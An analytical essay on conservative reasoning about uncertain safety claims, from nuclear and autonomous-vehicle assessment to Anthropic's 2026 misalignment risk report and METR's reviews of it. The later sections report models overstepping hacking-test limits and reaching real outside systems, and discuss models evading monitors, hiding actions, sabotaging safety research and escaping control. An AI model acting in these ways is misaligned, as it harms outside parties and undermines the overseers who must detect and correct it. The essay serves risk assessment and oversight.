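*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) took up the problem after a dispute over the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The software in the reactor's main protection system was supposed to have a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted that figure. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that people were fairly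 confident of 10⁻⁴, so they could safely treat 10⁻³ as true. Later tests supported 10⁻³ with high confidence.

To find out when such reasoning is valid, suppose an expert believes that the pfd is at most y, with doubt x, and will say nothing more. The worst case consistent with this has two parts:

- With probability 1 − x the claim is right, and the pfd is as high as the claim allows, which is y.
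- With probability x the claim is wrong, and the system fails every time.

The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For "one in ten million, 99% sure", y is 10⁻⁷ and x is 0.01, so the claim supports a failure probability of only about 1%. Changing the claim to one in ten billion, with the same confidence, would still support only about 1%. At Sizewell, justifying a failure probability of 10⁻³ from a belief in 10⁻⁴ would have required 99.91% confidence in that belief.

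This 1% applies only to the next demand, and Bishop and colleagues warn against reusing it for a whole lifetime. A system with a pfd of 0.01 would survive 1,000 demands with probability 0.004%. But the expert's original statement implies that the chance of surviving them is at least 98.99%, because with probability 99% the pfd is at most 10⁻⁷, and such a system almost always survives. This calculation requires the claim and the doubt as separate numbers, so it can't be done once they have been merged into one.

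### Clean operation and fallback claims

The bound improves quickly once the system starts working. If it handles one demand correctly, it doesn't fail every time. After n demands without a failure, the worst remaining case is a pfd of roughly 1/n, because a much higher pfd would probably have caused a failure already and a much lower one adds less to the chance of failure. When the doubt x is small, the worst-case failure probability is roughly y + 0.37x/n.

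Bishop and colleagues calculated exact values for a claim that the pfd is at most 0.0005:

| Clean demands | 90% sure | 99% sure | 99% sure, including 50% that there are no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0030 | 0.0028 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 | 0.00028 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 |

In the middle columns, the number never falls below the original 0.0005, however long the system works, because the expert has given no reason to believe anything better. It does fall below 0.0005 in the last column, because there the expert also thinks the software may be perfect. That belief is reasonable for a short program that somebody has proved correct, but not for a standard language model, whose chance of giving a harmful answer is never exactly 0.

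All of this assumes that the demands represent real use and that somebody notices every failure. For a claimed failure probability of one in ten million, held with 99% confidence, the contribution from doubt shrinks to the size of the claim itself after about 37,000 demands without a failure.

It is also harsh to assume that a system fails every time if its safety case is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, let the assessor state a less extreme fallback. In their example, engineers are 99% sure that an accident has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per demand, and certain that it is no higher than 10⁻³ even if they are wrong. The bound is

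0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is still 10,000 times the figure in the safety case. The paper gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of assessments that went badly wrong.

A chain of fallback claims can lower the bound. Suppose the engineers can also show that, if the first claim is wrong, they are 90% sure of 10⁻⁶. The 10⁻³ then applies to only a tenth of the original doubt, and the bound falls to about 10⁻⁶. Making the first claim a thousand times stronger would have achieved almost nothing, so the extra effort should go into the fallback claim. To find realistic numbers, the paper recommends studying how often an industry's safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. Aviation has decades of such records, but frontier AI has hardly any.

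### Conservative Bayesian inference and self-driving cars

These bounds come from conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, and few engineers can defend one in detail. In the conservative version, engineers state only the beliefs they can defend and calculate the worst answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to autonomous vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They started from a RAND Corporation study of how many miles a vehicle must drive without killing anyone to show that it is as safe as a human driver. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND's method gives 275 million miles for 95% confidence. The same calculation requires about 3,000 clean tests for a failure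 rate of 0.001.

RAND's calculation leaves out anything a manufacturer knew before the road tests. Suppose the manufacturer is already 90% sure that its vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver, perhaps because a simple, separately verified system can always bring it to a safe stop. The worst prior consistent with this puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where bad vehicles are hardest to tell from acceptable ones. The manufacturer then needs 69 million miles without a death to raise the odds in its favour from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, which is 95%. If it starts only 10% sure, the odds are 1 to 9 against and it needs 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure.

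Deaths make the method much stricter. After 43 deaths, supporting a rate 20% below the human one takes 79 billion miles, even with the same 90% belief, compared with 6.4 billion for an assessor who began by treating all rates as equally likely. The worst prior now assumes that the vehicle is nearly perfect if the manufacturer's belief is right, so each death counts heavily against that belief.

Zhao and colleagues also show that an attempt at caution can make an assessor overconfident. An assessor might pick the prior that gives the highest expected death rate and assume it is pessimistic for every question. For ten miles without a death, that prior puts the assessor's 10% doubt on vehicles that kill someone about every ten miles. Ten miles without a death are strong evidence against such vehicles, so the assessor's confidence that the vehicle is as safe as a human driver rises to 96%. In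 the correct worst case, confidence is still 90% after ten miles and takes the full 69 million to reach 95%. Very dangerous vehicles raise the expected death rate but are easy to rule out, so a conservative assessor must find the worst prior again for each new question.

Software updates add a further difficulty. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death and the manufacturer is 99% sure that version B is no worse. Version B then needs another 19 million miles. If the manufacturer is only 80% sure, version B needs 170 million, which is more than version A needed. This is because a belief that B is no worse than A is weaker support than a direct belief that B is safe. AI developers face this problem with every new model. For example, Google DeepMind's assumption about models built between rounds of tests depends on how sure the company is that each one is no worse than the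 tested model.

### From reactors to frontier AI

In a frontier AI safety case, the doubt x could come from an estimate of confidence in the whole argument, built up from confidence in its parts. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. For the claim to hold, monitoring must detect the attack within a day, staff must revise the safety case within five more, and the shutdown must follow within another day. These three steps, together with assumptions about the evidence, made up the seven parts that each needed about 99.3% confidence.

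They used two methods from Assurance 2.0. One multiplies the confidences together, which assumes that the parts are independent. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. This makes no assumption about independence, so it gives the lowest confidence that the parts allow. There is also a simple upper limit, because the whole argument can't be more likely to hold than its weakest part:

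| Confidence in each of seven parts | Lowest possible for the whole | If the parts are independent | Highest possible for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |

If confidence in each part is 90%, a report of "48% confident" would depend almost entirely on the assumption that the parts are independent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that assumption in their own example, where monitoring, revision and shutdown may share a budget and a team. With their first set of illustrative numbers, multiplying the confidence levels gave an overall confidence of 20%, while adding the doubts gave 0%.

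Even if a developer is 95% sure that releasing a model has at most a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, the x + y − xy formula supports only a 5% upper bound. After 20 releases without a catastrophe, the bound would still be about 0.09%. That assumes every release is as safe as the last, which may not hold because newer models are usually more capable. The 5% is an upper bound rather than an estimate, since catastrophe isn't certain even if the safety case is flawed. To justify a smaller upper bound, the developer needs an argument about what would happen if the first argument failed.

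In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented Assurance 2.0, no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use, because both methods give very low results for any long argument and largely ignore its structure. Their new method depends on how the parts support the claim. If tests and code analysis look for the same faults in different ways, having both should raise confidence. If two parts cover separate halves of the system, a weighted average is more suitable. Multiplication is still right for some steps. Barrett and colleagues' 99.3% is therefore the requirement for one kind of argument, as they cautioned, and a case with several independent lines of support might need a lower figure.

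Other recent criticism concerns the arguments people attach these numbers to. Feakins and colleagues object that frontier safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers instead argue from design decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. Feakins and colleagues also fault the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues used, because it gives evidence for its claim of no risk from novel attacks but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim.

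This criticism also affects the mathematics. The vehicle manufacturer needed only 69 million miles because its design gave it good reasons for confidence before the tests began. A developer whose case consists almost entirely of tests starts with little confidence and needs far more testing. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* adds another source of doubt, which is that AI tools can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody at the company properly understands.

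### Whether numbers on arguments mislead

Many safety engineers distrust all such calculations. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that every one could give absurd results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe one case in which lowering confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another, an argument had two parts with confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger part into ten pieces, each still at 95%, raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

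A precise-looking number can also lead decision-makers to overlook the concerns of people who understand the risks better. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on risk calculations that left out much of the uncertainty.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words are unreliable too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials gave the plan a "fair chance", which different readers interpreted differently. They also say that assessors should calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound and trying hard to refute it. An argument with a nearly worthless list of hazards would be rejected before that calculation. Each of the ten pieces would rest on less evidence than the whole, so an honest assessor would give each one less than 95%.

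The reply works well for the hazard list but less well for the split, because it relies on the assessor to lower the ten numbers by the right amount. A reader who sees only the final 90.9% can't tell whether the assessor did so. Bloomfield and Rushby's more modest uses for the numbers seem sound: comparing two arguments, or finding the step where more work would help most. The numbers are much weaker support for putting a single value of x into a formula about catastrophe. If assessors' values for x run from 1% to 10%, the bound should also be given as 1% to 10%.

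### What a lower bound adds

When the pessimistic number is below the limit, the engineers are right that accepting the system doesn't require a lower bound. A lower bound becomes useful when the pessimistic number is above the limit.

The belief "one in ten million, 99% sure" implies a lower bound as well as an upper one. In the best case, the pfd is 0 if the claim is right and just above 10⁻⁷ if it is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.01 × 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁹, so the range is 10⁻⁹ to 0.01. A second system that has failed repeatedly in tests might have a range of 0.008 to 0.01. An engineer who reports only the pessimistic number gives 0.01 for both, so both would be rejected under a limit of 0.001.

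The two systems need different treatment. The first may or may not be acceptable. Its upper bound is high only because the expert has ruled out so little, and four failure-free, representative demands would bring the bound below 0.001. The second system is unacceptable and needs a new design, and further tests would mostly confirm that.

A lower bound from observed failures also depends less on the argument being sound than an upper bound does. If a protection system fails three times in 1,000 representative tests, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its pfd is about 0.0008, which refutes a claim of 10⁻⁴. A hazard the engineers overlooked could make an upper bound wrong, but it would only raise the true pfd, so the refutation would stand.

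## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: uncertainty inside a one-word rating

The experts who assessed the Sizewell B reactor disagreed about a numerical claim, that its software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Frontier AI developers usually publish a one-word rating instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, contains 55 pages of argument about the chance that misaligned models contribute to a catastrophe and gives an overall rating of "low".

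The rating concerns the risk that a model will use its access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including deliberately weak work on safety research, hidden flaws in code that help later models, escape from the company's computers and interference in government decisions. The rating covers models as of 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable, fully informed person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model.

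### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's earlier ratings all contained the words "very low". In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used nearly the same phrase in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. In April it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models, so it had already kept the words "very low" once when it thought the risk had risen.

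In August, Anthropic changed its risk rating to "low". It explained in the system card for Mythos 5.1 that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, although it still believed that its arguments probably supported a lower rating.

The UK's AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left the internet on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% range for that rate is 10% to 36%. Claude models had also gained access to real systems belonging to outsiders during other tests, after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection.

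These are counts of overreach in hacking tests, and nobody knows how to convert them into a probability of catastrophe. They could reasonably lower someone's confidence in an argument that models behave well when it matters, but they don't show by how much.

Most readers will have seen only that the one-word rating changed. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate and cited the incidents, but not that the company thought its arguments still supported "very low". The Next Web did report this, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The rating also does not show how divided Anthropic was over raising it. The same article quoted a review of the draft, which Anthropic had commissioned from Mythos 5 itself, that described the decision as "genuinely contested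 inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

### One word for two kinds of change

Suppose "very low" means an annual chance of catastrophe below 0.001 and "low" means 0.001 to 0.01. Anthropic has published no such scale, and all the numbers here are invented.

| Situation | Best guess | Range | Word for the best guess | Word for the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incidents | 0.0002 | 0.00005 to 0.0008 | Very low | Very low |
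| More doubt, same best guess | 0.0002 | 0.00001 to 0.008 | Very low | Low |
| More danger | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.008 | Low | Low |

A company that bases its rating on the upper end of the range would move from "very low" to "low" in either of the last two situations. Greater danger calls for stronger safeguards or a slower release, while greater doubt calls for investigation, and a reassuring result can lower the rating again without any change to the models. Anthropic's explanation suggests that the August rating reflected greater doubt, but that explanation appears in the report's text and not in the rating itself.

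Letting doubt raise the rating is defensible. Anthropic defines risk as expected harm, which averages over all possibilities, including that its safety argument is wrong. As the pessimistic bounds for engineering safety cases showed, a small doubt about an argument can add far more risk than would remain if the argument were right. On this reading, "very low" was the risk assuming the arguments hold, "low" was the average after allowing for doubt, and Anthropic was right to publish the average. Readers would still want both figures, because the difference between them measures how much of the risk comes from doubt.

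The lack of a scale also makes disagreement hard to interpret. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz was inclined to call the risk "medium", but noted that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". He and Anthropic may hold quite different views of the danger, or they may only be defining the words differently.

### The sum behind the rating

Anthropic did break the risk into parts that could take numbers. Its formula amounts to

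total risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment + unlisted pathways + engineered misalignment

Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it exists. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. All three kinds arise by accident and act through one of the eight pathways. Engineered misalignment is caused deliberately by a person or another AI, for instance by poisoning training data.

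Each of the three accidental kinds is then a product:

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that nobody prevents

Mowshowitz calls these equations accounting identities, true by definition but with terms nobody can measure. That is fair, but the equations do show which judgements the rating needs. Anthropic supports those judgements with eight numbered claims. Known misalignment certainly exists, since the company has observed it, but Anthropic argues that the expected harm from it is low and that safeguards would probably prevent most of that harm. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, and only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it exists. For context-dependent misalignment, it argues that the combination of probability and harm is low. None of the eight claims is about how much harm unknown pervasive misalignment would do.

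Writing the risk as a sum also exposes an inconsistency. Anthropic wrote that its arguments supported "very low", but its Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is "low". A sum of positive terms can't be smaller than any one of them, so, as Mowshowitz points out, the total was at least "low" before anyone considered the incidents. Anthropic may have meant "very low" to cover only the accidental kinds of misalignment, or it may have used "low" more loosely in the claim than in the rating. Numerical estimates would have made the inconsistency obvious.

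### Putting ranges into the formula

The next table applies the formula to invented ranges, which are not Anthropic's and are not evidence about its models. Expected harm here means the chance that such misalignment causes a catastrophe within a year if nobody stops it, so that the formula gives a probability.

| Source of risk | Probability that it exists | Chance of catastrophe if unchecked | Fraction not prevented | Result |
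|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.000001 to 0.0003 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.003 to 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.000006 to 0.0056 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.0001 to 0.005 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.000001 to 0.00075 |
| Unlisted pathways | – | – | – | 0.000001 to 0.001 |
| Engineered | – | – | – | 0.000001 to 0.0005 |
| Total | – | – | – | 0.00001 to 0.00815 |

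The lower result in each row is the product of the lower ends of the ranges, and the upper result is the product of the upper ends. The total runs from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 120. Unknown pervasive misalignment accounts for 69% of the total's upper end, although its probability never exceeds 4%.

To see which factor matters most, an analyst can move one factor to its lower end and leave the others at their upper ends. Reducing the harm from pervasive misalignment to 0.01 lowers the total's upper end from 0.00815 to 0.00283. Reducing the probability of pervasive misalignment to 0.003 gives 0.00297, and reducing the fraction not prevented to 0.2 gives 0.00415. If Anthropic eliminated all known misalignment, the kind that users and journalists can see, the upper end would fall only to 0.00785.

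With these numbers, the upper end depends most on the harm, which none of the eight claims addresses. This is partly because the harm has the widest range in its row, but it has that range because no claim supports a narrower one. An analyst who distrusts the numbers can replace them and repeat the exercise in a minute, which isn't possible with "somewhat likely".

The entry for unlisted pathways is the hardest to defend at any value. Anthropic argues that its list of pathways is sufficient, but the same report describes a gap that its February *Risk Report* had missed. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons were off for about 50,000 outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, across some 133 million exchanges. A setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The February report had not treated the platforms these contractors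 used as a source of risk. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse when it looked back, but it raised its February rating from "very low" to "low" and concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely. Although the gap concerned misuse by people, not misalignment, it is still a reason to keep the upper end for unlisted pathways well above zero. Further analysis of the eight listed pathways would not bring it down.

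### One premise that moves many factors

The total reaches its upper end only if every factor is at its worst at once. If the factors were unrelated, that would be very unlikely, and the range would be far too pessimistic. But several of them depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the methods the company uses to monitor them.

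Claim 1 supports the low probability of pervasive misalignment because the main evidence is that Anthropic looked for it and didn't find it. Suppose an assessor begins with a 5% belief that a model is pervasively misaligned. If the model can't hide this, the tests might detect it 95% of the time, and after clean tests the probability falls to

0.05 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.003

If the model can hide it and the tests detect it only 20% of the time, the probability falls to just

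0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 0.04

The same test results support either end of the range in the table, depending on what one assumes about the model's ability to deceive its evaluators.

The other factors move the same way. A model that can act unnoticed has more of the eight pathways open to it, so the potential harm is greater, and the staff who would have to intervene are less likely to know that they should. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of Claim 1, that the three factors for pervasive misalignment take their lower values if it is true, and that they take their upper values if it is false. The risk is then

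0.95 × 0.000006 + 0.05 × 0.0056 ≈ 0.00029

About 98% of this comes from the 5% chance that Claim 1 is false. An assessor who averaged each of the three factors and then multiplied the averages would get 0.00002, which is too low by a factor of 13. An engineer makes the same mistake by multiplying the failure rates of two protection channels that run the same software.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and the first limitation it lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

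The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly in tests of reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and acting only at rare, well-chosen moments. Some of this evidence has since become weaker. In LinuxArena, a test where a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitoring model noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had meanwhile started using a stronger monitor, against which Mythos 5.1 went unnoticed up to 22% of the time, compared with 15% for Mythos Preview against the old one. Anthropic concluded that Claim 1 was not significantly weaker. It has not said what percentage would count as "strong" covert capability, so an outsider can't tell how far the models are from that level.

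Whether 22% is reassuring depends on how a misaligned model would behave. Anthropic argues that a model would probably need many attempts to cause serious harm, and that the company would notice at least one. If each attempt independently has a 22% chance of escaping notice, the probability that five all escape is 0.22⁵, or about 0.0005. But if the model has found a trick that the monitor never catches, that probability might be close to 22%. The test result alone doesn't show which case applies.

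The hacking incidents are mixed evidence about detection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of unauthorised access. The search had overlooked another set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four cases and no others as serious. This search was thorough, but it took place months after some of the events, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic started looking only because of similar trouble at OpenAI. The fourth case was outside the set of transcripts first searched, so a detection rate measured on that set would not have included it.

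### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since the first of these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it agreed that the risk was low. It mainly disagreed about whether a model might have "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that nobody would detect, and this slightly reduced its confidence. In March 2026, METR found the evidence in the Opus 4.6 report generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

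The October 2026 review was much more critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

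In terms of the formula, Jurkovic and colleagues relied on a small harm factor while leaving the probability of misalignment and the fraction not prevented highly uncertain. Suppose the probability could be as high as 0.2 and the safeguards might prevent nothing. If the model's limited ability keeps the harm factor at 0.01, pervasive misalignment contributes at most 0.2 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.002, which is still "low" on the invented scale. If the next model is capable enough to raise that factor to 0.2, the contribution could be 0.04. An agreement based on limited ability therefore stops holding as models improve, though one based on good safeguards might have continued to hold. Anthropic and METR both rated the risk "low", but the rating alone doesn't show that METR's agreement depends on the models' limited ability.

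The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed passages, but asked only for minor changes. The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. A reader who used only the public version to estimate the fraction of harm not prevented would probably have set the upper bound too low.

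METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's reports on the danger that AI will do AI research by itself and drastically speed it up. In May 2026, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is AI doubling the pace of progress, and in August the company judged that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

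METR's November interval for the speed-up at Anthropic was a factor of 1.3 to 3, and METR attributed most of that speed-up to AI. The threshold of 2 falls inside the interval, so the verdict is "undecided". Anthropic's finding that it saw no sustained doubling is consistent with this, but readers could easily take it to mean "not crossed".

METR has also done its own assessment of companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies start running without authorisation. A common numerical scale would be especially useful when one assessor examines several companies, because readers will want to compare the results and each company uses words in its own way.

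### A range without failure data

No AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, so there is no failure rate to estimate. An assessor can still separate what the evidence establishes from what it leaves open. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrated this in a May 2026 brief with a six-sided die. One face has a star, two are blank and three are hidden. The chance of rolling a star is 1/6 if all the hidden faces are blank and 4/6 if they all have stars, and the evidence doesn't narrow that range.

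A person who has to name one number might count each hidden face as half a star and say 2.5/6, or about 42%. Someone who had seen every face of a twelve-sided die with five stars could give the same number. The range distinguishes the two cases. It also shows how much checking helps, since looking at one hidden face narrows the range by exactly 1/6, whichever symbol is there.

Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics from the 1960s and 1970s, turns this into a method. The assessor divides a total weight of 1 among three possibilities: the evidence supports the claim, counts against it, or doesn't settle the matter. The unsettled weight corresponds to the hidden faces. The lower bound on the probability that the claim is false is the weight against it, and the upper bound is that weight plus the unsettled weight.

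Claim 1 again serves as an example, with invented weights. An assessor at the company might assign 0.90 to the models lacking strong covert capabilities and 0.02 to the models having them, leaving 0.08 unassigned. The probability that the claim is false is then between 0.02 and 0.10. If pervasive misalignment contributes 0.000006 when Claim 1 is true and 0.0056 when it is false, its overall contribution is between 0.00012 and 0.00057.

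An outside reviewer who thinks the tests prove less might put only 0.50 on the claim, the same 0.02 against it, and leave 0.48 unsettled. The reviewer's range would then run from 0.00012 to 0.0028. Both people have the same lower bound, but only the reviewer's upper bound is high enough to count as "low" instead of "very low" on the invented scale. They disagree only about how much weight to leave unsettled, and better tests of covert capability would reduce that weight.

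These ranges are narrower than the table's range for the same contribution, 0.000006 to 0.0056, because they use what the assessors said about how likely Claim 1 is. They are somewhat too narrow, because they were calculated as if the two contributions were known exactly.

A probability box does a similar job for a quantity with many possible values, such as the size of the harm. The assessor draws two curves for the chance that the harm is below each level, and claims only that the true curve is somewhere between them. The chain of fallback claims in engineering safety cases ("99% sure of this limit, certain of that one") gives one edge of such a box. Neither tool adds knowledge, but both keep the assessor from replacing an unknown value with a number in the middle without saying so.

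### How often judged ranges miss

All these weights and ranges come from judgement, and the ranges people give are usually too narrow. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey examined more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns by senior financial executives. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. If their errors followed a bell curve centred on the right value, the ranges should have been about 2.7 times as wide.

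Language models have also been overconfident. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues asked several models for 99% ranges on estimation questions, and the ranges contained the answer 65% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, but this is a reason to be cautious about using a panel of models in place of experts, as Barrett and colleagues did, because the panel could be overconfident in the same way every time.

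Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges by widening them in line with past errors, which raised coverage to 99%. This correction requires questions with known answers. A company can't score its forecasts of catastrophe, but it can ask the same staff for ranges on things it will soon find out, such as how often the next model will evade the monitor, how many cases of unauthorised access the next large search will find, or whether an outside tester will discover a gap in the monitoring. If the staff's 90% ranges on these questions contain the answer only half the time, readers should also widen the staff's ranges on catastrophe. The amount would still be a guess, because skill at predicting next month's test results may not carry over to events that have never happened.

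### The case for words

A serious argument supports Anthropic's decision to give a one-word rating instead of a number. A probability of 0.0003 looks measured or calculated, when in fact a few people in a meeting chose the inputs. Anthropic makes a similar point in its chapter on automated research, where it writes that the probabilities "are difficult to assess" and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. People also drop a number's caveats when they repeat it, as news reports did with METR's estimate of the speed-up. A long product of probabilities is also easy to manipulate, because anyone who wants a smaller answer can add another factor below 1.

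The last objection is the most worrying, and ranges only partly answer it. A suspicious reader can check whether each upper end is high enough and whether the factors vary independently, but only if the company publishes the ranges and factors. It would be a mistake to compare the total from such a table with a nuclear plant's failure rate as though the two were equally reliable.

The other objections are much stronger against a single number than against a range. A range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 120 implies little precision. If the people assessing the risk have no consensus, that is a reason to publish their separate ranges, from which readers would have learned far more about the contested August decision than they did from the word. Using a word also involves a claim to knowledge. When Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low", it claimed to know that the risk, or its doubt about the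 risk, had passed some boundary, but it didn't say where the boundary is. As a result, nobody can later show that the rating was wrong, so it can't be used to assess the company's judgement.

A company that still refuses to publish numbers can at least rate its best guess and its confidence separately. In METR's updated review of the February report, the reviewers score their agreement with a claim separately from the rigour of the argument and the adequacy of the information behind it. Anthropic could have written "best guess: very low; confidence: reduced since April", which is shorter than the explanation it gave and would have been harder for headline writers to misread.
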